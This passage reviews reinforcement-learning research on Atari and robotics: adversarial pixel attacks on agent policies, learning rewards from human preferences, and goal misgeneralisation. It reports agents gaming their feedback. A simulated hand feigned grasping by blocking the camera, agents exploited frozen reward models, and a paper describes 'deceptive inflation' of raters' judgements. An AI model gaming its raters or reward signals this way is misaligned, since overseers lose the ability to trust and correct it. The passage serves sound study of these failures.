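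The benefit of regularisation was much clearer when the agents could go on learning. The group trained the networks from the default settings for another 50 million frames on each new setting. Those that had originally learned with regularisation scored higher in all nine cases. They reached 4,105 points at level 5 of Hero, compared with 497 without regularisation, and 96 in Breakout with invisible bricks, compared with 69.

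Regularisation gave the networks features that were easier to reuse, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the same two methods also narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new levels of another game. An agent trained this way would still need to practise in its new surroundings, and could make serious mistakes while doing so.

### Invisible changes to the picture

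In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made changes that people could not see, unlike the changes described above. The group included Pieter Abbeel, who had worked on the Berkeley robot.

Computer vision researchers already knew about *adversarial examples*, which are images that someone has altered slightly in order to fool a network. They work because a network adds up a very large number of inputs. DQN receives 28,224 brightness values at a time. Suppose that the network's preference for "up" over "down" is a weighted sum of these values, and that every weight has a size of 0.02, some positive and some negative. An attacker shifts each brightness by only 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, but always in the direction that favours "down". The tiny effects all add up:

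$$28{,}224\times 0.02\times 0.001\approx 0.56$$

In Pong, where Q-values lie roughly between −1 and 1, a shift of 0.56 could easily reverse the agent's choice of action. Random noise of the same size would typically cause a shift of only about 0.003, which is 168 times smaller, because most of the small changes would cancel out.

A real network is not a simple weighted sum, but it behaves much like one over very small changes. Huang and colleagues used the *fast gradient sign method*, which works out for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would do more harm:

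$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\eta$ is the change the attacker adds to it. The loss $J$ measures how far the network's output $y$ is from choosing its highest-ranked action with certainty. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives each pixel's effect on that loss, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change.

The group trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, then attacked them. It used three training methods: DQN, A3C and TRPO, another method that adjusts the policy directly. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by at least half. Agents trained with all three methods were vulnerable, but those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The group plotted its results as curves and gave no single figure for each method.

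Another type of attack changed only a few pixels, but by a large amount, and lowered the scores most. In Pong, the most damaging change was to draw a false ball below the real one.

The attacker did not need a copy of the agent's network either. Changes designed to fool one network often fooled another that had learned the same game, even one trained by a different method, though they usually did less harm.

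A change of 0.001 is smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels. Saving the altered picture would erase the change, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network. Huang and colleagues thought that paint on a road might one day mislead a self-driving car, but their experiments did not test anything like that.

These results are weak evidence of how often an agent will fail by accident, because ordinary wear or bad lighting will not change 28,224 pixels in exactly the ways that make it fail. They matter most where someone has a reason to cause a failure. They also show that a good average score does not limit how badly an agent can do on images that look normal to people.

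### Frostbite and the question of new goals

Cognitive scientists made the broadest criticism of DQN. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared how people and DQN learn the game Frostbite. The player must build an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and get inside before time runs out, while avoiding bears and other dangers.

They used published results for DQN and for a later version that draws more often on the most useful memories. In this table 100% is the score of a professional player who had practised for about two hours:

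| Player | Hours of play | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 1.5% |
| DQN | 924 | less than 10% |
| DQN with improved replay | 2 | less than 3.5% |
| DQN with improved replay | 116 | 19% |
| DQN with improved replay | 231 | 46% |
| DQN with improved replay | 924 | 83% |

Two of the researchers then tried the game themselves. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes of practice they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. The test was informal and both players already knew a lot about the game, but better controls would hardly close so large a gap.

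Lake and colleagues were more interested in how people can use what they have learned. Someone who can play Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score, finish just ahead of a friend, catch as many fish as possible, touch every ice floe exactly once, or teach another person to play.

DQN cannot take on any of these goals without more training, because its Q-values predict one particular reward and it has no separate model of the game from which to calculate new Q-values. Even when the goal is the lowest score, picking the action with the lowest Q-value would not reliably work, because every Q-value assumes good play from the next step onwards. A player with a model of the game can use the same model to pursue a new goal.

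They also wrote that changing the colour or appearance of objects would have "devastating consequences" for DQN unless it was retrained. They did not test this, but later experiments on other games supported the general point. DQN's inability to change goals follows from the way it works, so it needs no experiment to confirm it. If the user of such an agent realises that the goal was wrong, they cannot simply tell the agent. Someone has to write a new reward and repeat much of the training.

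### Was the comparison fair?

People bring years of experience to a new game, while DQN starts with random weights. Lake and colleagues accepted this objection and said it was their point. They thought machines would need similar starting knowledge, including a basic grasp of objects, physics and other people's intentions, and they doubted that ordinary training on many games would supply it. One network that had first learned 13 Atari games could reach scores on new games in one or two million frames instead of four or five million. That was still at least four and a half hours of play, while people seemed to reach those scores in minutes.

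Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They accepted that intelligent agents need prior knowledge and models of the world, but wanted agents to learn these. They argued that researchers can write down the laws of physics, but not everything a person knows about cookery, conversation, or igloos and polar bears. They also pointed out that newer versions of DQN already needed less data.

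The Frostbite figures support both sides. Improved replay raised the final score from under 10% to 83%, so some of DQN's weakness was due to an early version of the method. But an agent that scores less than half as much as the professional after 231 hours of practice is still far from learning as people do. The two sides disagreed mainly about where knowledge should come from, and neither claimed that DQN already had it.

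A similar defence applies to the tests on altered games. The agents had never trained on varied versions of a game, so a routine that fitted one version would have earned the same score as a general rule, and nothing in their training favoured the general rule. On this view, the experiments revealed the narrowness of the training more than a basic flaw in neural networks.

Witty and colleagues trained some of their Amidar agents with 50 random actions at the start of every game. These agents beat the original agent in every test, and earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games and when starting from positions reached by human players. Using a smaller network also helped, though less. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos (2017) reported early results in which an A3C agent playing Pong became more resistant to adversarial images after further training on noisy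 or altered ones.

Simple variety in training may work better than more elaborate remedies. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) found that standard deep RL methods coped with change better than methods designed specifically for it.

Varied training helps most when its designers can predict what will change. Random opening moves and sticky actions expose an agent to more positions within the same game, but not to new colours, layouts or rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had trained with sticky actions. These agents still lost much of their skill on altered Atari games, although most of the altered games were no harder for people than the originals.

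## 2017–2018: replacing the game score with human judgement

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggested human feedback as one remedy for the circling boat in CoastRunners. Six months later, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to use it with deep networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. Instead, people watched pairs of short clips of the agents and picked the better one.

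The method suits tasks that are easy to judge but hard to describe. Without it, an engineer training a robot to scramble an egg would have to write a reward in terms of the robot's sensors, and any simple formula would probably leave something out. Most people can tell whether the robot is scrambling the egg properly, even if they couldn't write the formula or steer the robot's joints.

An Atari agent needs a reward at each of millions of steps, far more than a person could provide. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer, and the agent learned from its predictions.

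### Comparing two clips

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The program trains the reward model to agree with the choices people have made.

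For Atari, the reward model receives the same four small grey pictures as DQN and outputs a single number. The group painted over the score so that the network could not learn to read it. They also hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, which DQN's designers had not done.

The raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They played each game for five minutes, read a short guide to good and bad play, and then spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips.

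#### From choices to rewards

A choice applies to a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward for every step. The program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and turns the two totals into a probability:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are their totals, and the left side is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives each player's chance of winning.

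Suppose the agent returns the ball in one clip of Pong and misses it in another, and the reward model gives totals of 1.5 and 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73$$

If the person does choose it, training slightly raises the first total and lowers the second. If the person chooses the miss, training moves the totals in the opposite direction, by about 2.7 times as much, because the prediction was further off.

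People also sometimes click the wrong button. The group assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. The predicted probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference between two clips, so a single careless answer has a limited effect.

The group trained three reward models and averaged their predictions. They showed people the pairs of clips on which the three models disagreed most, hoping to learn more from each answer, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

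### Robots and Atari games without a score

On eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a four-legged robot walk, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The four-legged robot did better with human judgement than with labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the group had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

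The Atari tests used the same seven games as the first DQN paper and 5,500 human comparisons per game. For reference, the group also trained agents on *synthetic labels*, where a program looked up the real score and picked the clip that had earned more. Compared with agents trained directly on the score, the results were:

- **Enduro:** human comparisons produced a better player than the score did.
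- **Beam Rider and Pong:** synthetic labels matched the score or came close, even with only 3,300 of them.
- **Seaquest:** synthetic labels eventually came near the same level, but the agent learned more slowly.
- **Q\*bert:** synthetic labels did as well as in Seaquest, but the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The group suspected that short clips of this game are confusing to judge.
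- **Breakout and Space Invaders:** synthetic labels never caught up with the score. In Breakout the agent reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

In most games, human comparisons worked about as well as synthetic ones, or slightly worse. But each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Enduro is a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts with random moves rarely does this, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. People preferred any clip in which the car made progress towards passing, and the agent could learn from those preferences. It scored roughly as well as DQN on Enduro, so it outperformed the group's own algorithm (A2C) trained on the game score, but not every agent trained that way.

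This took little human work. The 5,500 pairs contain about 275,000 steps, roughly half a percent of the 50 million the agent played. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

The group also taught agents behaviours for which no score existed, this time with its own members judging the clips. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a hand-written reward for the same task that took two hours to write and produced a much less elegant backflip.

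In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. Lake and colleagues had said a person could adopt this kind of new goal at once. The agent still needed fresh training, but nobody had to write a new reward function.

### Pong rallies that never end

To test whether people had to keep answering during training, the group collected all the comparisons at the start. They trained the reward model on those, then had the agent maximise the predicted reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but did not learn to score them. It hit the ball back and forth endlessly in the same pattern.

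The labels in this test were synthetic, so human error cannot explain the result. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so they probably showed many missed balls and few won points. A reward model trained on them would learn much more about losing than about winning. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, add that a reward model has to extrapolate to situations on which it has received no feedback, and may overestimate their reward. The agent is then rewarded for seeking out those situations.

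The endless rally resembles the scoring loops in Krull and CoastRunners, except that the flaw was in a learned reward rather than the game's own scoring. When comparisons continued throughout training, the reward model could also learn from the agent's newer behaviour.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from the camera image. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. More comparisons would not have solved this problem, but OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

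If a few early attempts happened to look like a grasp, people would have preferred those clips, and training would have made such movements more common, even if the robot did not know that anyone was watching.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the general case where raters see only part of a scene. In their model, raters form a belief about what they cannot see and judge each clip by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours whatever looks best to the raters.

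Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose that holding the object is worth 1, and that raters who see the hand covering the object think there is an 80% chance that the robot has grasped it. A real grasp looks the same to them as a fake one, so both are worth 0.8 in their eyes. If a real attempt succeeds half the time and the failures are obvious, the two strategies compare like this:

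| Strategy | True value | Value to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the object | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hold the hand in front of it | 0 | 0.8 |

With enough comparisons, the reward model will learn the last column very accurately, and the agent will choose the fake grasp. The white lines worked because they changed what the raters could see.

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises this apparent value but is not the best one must do at least one of two things: lead raters to overestimate its results more than they would the best policy's (*deceptive inflation*), or sacrifice real value to make a better impression (*overjustification*). The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who are consistent apart from some random error. Real raters are less reliable, so these assumptions favour the method.

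If designers know what raters cannot see and how raters interpret what they do see, the designers can sometimes correct for the raters' limited view. In other cases, even unlimited comparisons do not determine the true reward.

### Adding demonstrations

Human comparisons also help little when the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never earns a reward, so a person comparing two clips usually has no reason to prefer either.

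Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore started each agent with recordings of an expert player. (Borja Ibarz is not the Ibarz who reviewed robot learning with Levine and Finn.) They used a version of DQN that first learns to imitate the recordings and then continues with RL, using rewards from a reward model. They tested it on nine games, including three they chose because they are hard to explore. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic.

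With about a thousand comparisons, the agent did better than pure imitation in seven of the nine games. When trained on comparisons without demonstrations, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

The next table shows average scores with the full number of synthetic labels. In these runs the program also created extra comparisons, by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. The last column is for the same kind of agent, trained on the game's real score:

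| Game | Expert's recordings | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

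The learned reward did better than the real score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. Ibarz and colleagues point out that this was not an equal test, because the agents in the last column received the score at every step, while the comparisons used to train the learned reward covered less than 1% of play.

The worst result is in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface its submarine for air. Running out of air brought only a small penalty, and staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies. It also didn't learn from the comparisons how much more it is worth to bring rescued divers to the surface. A rater who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10, so the size of a reward is hard to learn from choices. DQN had lost similar information by clipping rewards.

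#### What the human raters taught

In some runs, contractors made the comparisons. Their labels worked better than synthetic ones only in Beam Rider, and worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, an error rate that does little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

The people judging the clips wanted slightly different things from what the game score measures. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the player died, though the game takes no points away for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then sometimes gain by missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

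The contractors also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to help, but this created what the group calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same pointless behaviour. In Enduro, the same tendency to reward progress had made human judgement better than the score.

### Measuring the exploitation of a reward model

Atari games are convenient for studying this because the real score still exists, even if the agent never receives it. Ibarz and colleagues used that score to check the reward models in two ways.

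The researchers recorded stretches of play by trained agents and plotted the learned reward for each stretch against the game score. If the two agreed perfectly, all the points on the plot would lie on a straight line. Reward models trained on synthetic labels came reasonably close in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. The match was rougher over 25 steps, so an agent could exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment.

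This check covers only situations that a trained agent reaches. For the second check, the group froze the reward model from their best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They tracked both the predicted reward and the real score during training. If the reward model had captured the game, starting with the finished model should have made learning easier.

The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, so someone watching only the predicted reward would have missed the failure.

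When comparisons continued during training, the group saw the same pattern only briefly. An agent would find a loophole, and its predicted reward would rise while its score fell. Clips of the new behaviour were then compared and labelled as bad, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the loop is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

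That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiments support, because most of the labels came from a program that had access to the real score. Unlike a human rater, such a program cannot be fooled by a hand that is in front of an object and only appears to grasp it. Continued feedback corrects the exploitation of a loophole only if the rater recognises it, and otherwise reinforces it. Feedback also works only after the behaviour has become common enough to appear in the clips, which is too late if a single occurrence causes serious damage.

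#### Why a frozen model fails

The new agent and the reward model were not trained together. Early in training, the new agent makes mistakes that may be rare in the reward model's training data, and its exploration can reach states the first agent never visited.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. When they let the first agent train longer between rounds of comparisons, without changing the number of comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model ran worse. Longer training had filled the comparisons with examples of good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the model therefore learned little that would help an untrained agent.

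A simpler world had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. Reward models sometimes assigned high values to parts of the outer room that the first agent had seldom visited. Averaging five models reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. These environments are small, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that the same causes explain the Atari failures. But their results show that good behaviour from the first agent is poor evidence that the reward model has captured the goal.

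Another option is to keep a hand-written reward and use comparisons only to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that rewards repaired this way could train new agents to a near-optimal level in three simulated tasks. In one of them, controlling a patient's blood sugar, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the original.

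### Where the goal is specified now

Written instructions for the contractors took the place of a hand-written reward function. For the one-legged robot, the first priority was that its centre move to the right, and if two clips were about equal, contractors were to choose the one in which the robot was higher. These instructions are still a specification and can be incomplete like any other. A learned reward also depends on what raters can see. The simulator's original rewards included a penalty for large torques, which Christiano and colleagues removed because forces are not visible in a clip.

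The advantage of human feedback is that people can react to behaviour they did not foresee. The designers of CoastRunners' scoring would have had to anticipate that the boat might circle in the lagoon, whereas a rater only has to see it happen and prefer something else. But the agent can now exploit errors in the reward model and in the raters' judgement. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to learned rewards as well as written ones, so a nearly correct reward model can still be hackable.

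*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. It proposes training simpler agents to help people judge more capable ones. If an agent writes a novel, for example, helper agents could summarise the plot and check the grammar. Whether the helpers' mistakes would add up or cancel out was an open question.

The method soon moved from games to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early language model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, GPT-2 summarised articles mostly by copying whole sentences, perhaps partly because some raters took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Versions of the method were later used to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

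According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

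## 2018–2026: superhuman scores and failures on altered games

While some researchers tested agents on altered games, others kept raising scores on the original ones. DQN had scored well below the professional tester on many of them. By 2019 the best agents beat the tester on 51 or 52 of the 57 games then in common use, but they often learned almost nothing on the rest.

### Agent57

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep RL agent to outscore the human tester on all 57 Atari games. The DeepMind agent used the same settings for every game but learned each one separately.

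Earlier agents had failed at two kinds of game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end and depends on the total time, with five seconds added for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier turns increased its time.

To encourage exploration, Agent57 adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

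$$r_j = r_{\text{game}} + \beta_j\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

The bonus is high when a screen differs from those seen earlier in the same episode, and up to five times higher if the screen is also new to the agent's whole training. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight $\beta_j$ on this bonus and its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward one minute away keeps 91% of its value with the highest factor and almost none with the lowest. Before each episode, a controller chooses a policy, favouring those that have recently scored well in the game.

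The novelty bonus can also work against the task. Badia and colleagues give the example of a small room in which stepping on a coin earns a point and ends the episode. A policy with a large bonus does best by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. A single network had difficulty learning the values of such different policies, so Agent57 uses separate networks for the score and for novelty.

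Agent57 outscored the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play. The last game in which it did so was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The tester was so good at Skiing that even a perfect run would reach only 108% on the scale where the tester is 100%. In Beam Rider, MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game, reached 27,469%. MuZero's average over all the games was higher than Agent57's, but in Venture it did no better than random play.

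Later agents needed much less practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares an agent called MEME after 200 million frames with Agent57 after 90 billion. MEME scored about twice as much in Asteroids and about a sixth as much in Alien. In 2023 an agent called BBF averaged roughly the tester's level across 26 games after about two hours of play on each, which is about as long as the tester had practised. That average can still include games on which BBF was well behind.

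### Compared with world records

Beating the tester was a modest standard. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compares agents with human world records, which were available for 58 games. The median world record is about 4,400% on the usual scale. An agent that scores 200% looks superhuman, but in a game with a record of 4,400% it has covered less than 5% of the distance from random play to the record.

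Toromanoff and colleagues also changed the time limit. Researchers usually stopped a game after 5 or 30 minutes, whereas people had set many of the records over several hours. The new rules let a game run for up to 100 hours but ended it early if the agent went five minutes without a reward.

Their best agent, Rainbow-IQN, was an improved version of Rainbow. After 200 million frames of training, its median score was 3.1% of the way from random play to the record, and it beat the record in four games. The comparison is harsh because a record is the best game anyone has registered, while the agent's score is an average of 100 games. But that difference alone can't explain a median as low as 3.1%. The comparison also predates Agent57, though Badia and colleagues agreed that agents remained far from optimal play in some games.

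Some of the low scores came from the training objective. In Bowling, reward clipping made the large reward for a run of strikes worth no more than the reward for a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, it found that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and spent its training collecting that bonus repeatedly. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Kangaroo, Tutankham, Elevator Action and Krull. Evolved networks had found ways to score endlessly in the last two games five years earlier.

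### The coin at the end of the level

In Bowling and Bank Heist, the agent's reward differed from what people wanted. An agent can also go wrong when the reward is right, and the standard example is CoinRun. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built this platform game for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the 2018 study of overfitting. A program generates the levels, so their obstacles vary. The agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which in the original game is always at the far end of the level.

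Langosco, Koch and colleagues later moved the coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but often ran past the coin to the end.

At least two rules fit everything the agent had experienced in training:

| Rule | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
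| Go to the end of the level | Gets the coin | Gets it only if it is in the way |

Both rules earn the same reward in training, so which one the network learns depends on other things, such as which is easier to represent. If it learns the unintended rule, the result is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

The circling boat in CoastRunners had a different problem from the CoinRun agents. The boat was rewarded for hitting targets, and it did hit them, so changing the reward could help. CoinRun's reward was already correct, and its agents needed different training levels. The more often the researchers moved the coin during training, the less often the agents ignored it. An agent that kept learning after the coin moved could also correct itself, because it would miss out on reward each time it missed the coin. More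 training would not correct the boat in this way, because it would still be rewarded for circling.

Generating many levels is not enough if they all share a regularity. The original CoinRun varied the obstacles but always put the coin in the same position.

### Watching the wrong paddle in Pong

Pong, Atari's simplest game, contains a similar regularity. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay, so the opponent's height and the ball's height are more than 99% correlated. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes how researchers discovered that agents were using this correlation.

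SCoBots are agents that receive a list of objects and calculate simple relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree then chooses the action, so a person can read the reasons for each move. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

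The researchers then made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. SCoBots and agents that learned from pixels, including versions of DQN, fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone using them to check for this problem would have felt reassured.

The original agents already had the information they needed to follow the ball. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained SCoBots, the new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent.

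The same work found a reward problem in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so agents tended to stay there and punch. Hiding objects, which fixed the problem in Pong, would not fix this one, but an extra reward for getting closer to the joey did.

### Easier games, lower scores

The Pong result raised the possibility that agents depended on such cues in many games. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested this with HackAtari, software that alters a game by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. They mostly made games easier or changed their appearance. Earlier studies had often made games harder, so a low score might only have reflected the added difficulty.

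The researchers tested agents on 17 games with about 30 variations, without further training. These are typical scores for DQN and for IMPALA, a method in which many copies of an agent gather experience at once:

| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 |
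| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 | 281 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 |

IMPALA coped best among the pixel agents and stayed above the human level on average, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suggest its learning rule and way of collecting data may have helped, but they did not test this. IMPALA also had a more complex network than most of the others.

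SCoBots had the smallest average drop in performance, about 20%. Agents that received lists of objects were largely unaffected by changes of colour, but changes to how a game worked still caused large drops.

#### How people did

In an online study, about 130 people each played one of the 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played an altered version for 15. Average scores rose from the original to the altered version in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

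The study's results somewhat favor people. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Beginners also had more room to improve than an agent already close to the maximum score, such as DQN, which scored 19 out of 21 in Pong.

These advantages do not explain why an agent that nearly always wins at Pong loses badly when its opponent stands still. The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret because removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. An agent that had learned to punch would lose those points even if it recognised everything on the screen, so some of the drop in score may come from the faulty reward found in 2024 rather than from a misleading cue.

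### A different result in Pong

In October 2026, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with an invisible opponent, using new agents. All of them trained with PPO for 40 million frames. Some received pixels and others a list of objects, with two network designs for each kind of list:

| What the agent receives | Normal Pong | Opponent hidden |
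|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17 | 17 |
| Objects, with positions on the screen | 18 and 18 | −20 and −19 |
| Objects, with positions relative to the agent's paddle | 13 and 18 | 14 and 18 |

The pixel agent's performance did not drop, although that of the pixel agents in the 2024 study had fallen to the level of random play. Those agents also used PPO, but with different software and half as much training. The new result shows that an agent can learn Pong from pixels without relying on seeing its opponent. It remains unclear which difference in training mattered, or how this agent would perform against a stationary opponent.

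Relative positions seem to help because they give the agent the relationship it needs directly. If $p_i$ is an object's position and $p_0$ the player's, the agent receives $p_i-p_0$. When the whole picture shifts by some amount $b$, the shift cancels out:

$$(p_i+b)-(p_0+b)=p_i-p_0$$

An agent that has learned what to do when the ball is five pixels above its paddle can therefore do the same anywhere on the screen. When the picture was shifted, the better of the new designs lost about 1% of its performance, the same network with screen positions lost 50%, and the pixel agent lost 88%.

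The pixel agent lost only 7% over ten altered games, far less than the 2025 results might suggest. This does not mean that pixel agents have become robust, because the two studies made mostly different changes to the games and measured losses differently. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the pixel agent's score fell from 3,907 to 466, and the agents with relative positions also failed.

Using relative positions also has practical drawbacks. The experiments assumed software that found objects perfectly, and a person had to choose which object to measure from. In a simulated game of tag, an agent made 22.4 catches when it measured from itself, but only 1.4 when it measured from a fixed landmark. Another approach is to keep the picture but hide everything except the objects. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that this made agents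 more robust.

### Misaligned or just overfitted?

Blüml and colleagues call the policies in their study "misaligned" because the agents chose the right actions for the wrong reasons. People kept or improved their scores in most of the altered games, so the changes had not made the task too difficult. On this view, high scores in the original games hid the agents' failure to learn the task.

A simpler reading is that the agents overfitted, as in the earlier tests on altered games, because they had trained on only one version of each game. Calling the result misalignment can suggest that the agents had acquired a purpose of their own, when they may only have failed to recognise a picture.

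The two readings predict different behaviour after a game is altered. The CoinRun agents could still run and jump, but used those skills to reach the wrong place. In Boxing, an agent whose player has turned red may no longer be able to identify which figure it controls. Its score near zero is good evidence of a perceptual failure but poor evidence of a different goal. Most of the HackAtari results are scores, which cannot distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

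The strongest evidence for calling the agents "misaligned" comes from Pong, where the decision tree showed that SCoBots were matching the opponent's height. But even there, the agents had learned to use the wrong cue for the right goal, returning the ball. This is a *shortcut*, unlike the behavior in CoinRun, where agents went somewhere other than the coin. Overfitting can produce both, so the two readings are compatible. For most of the other games, nobody has shown which rule the agents learned.

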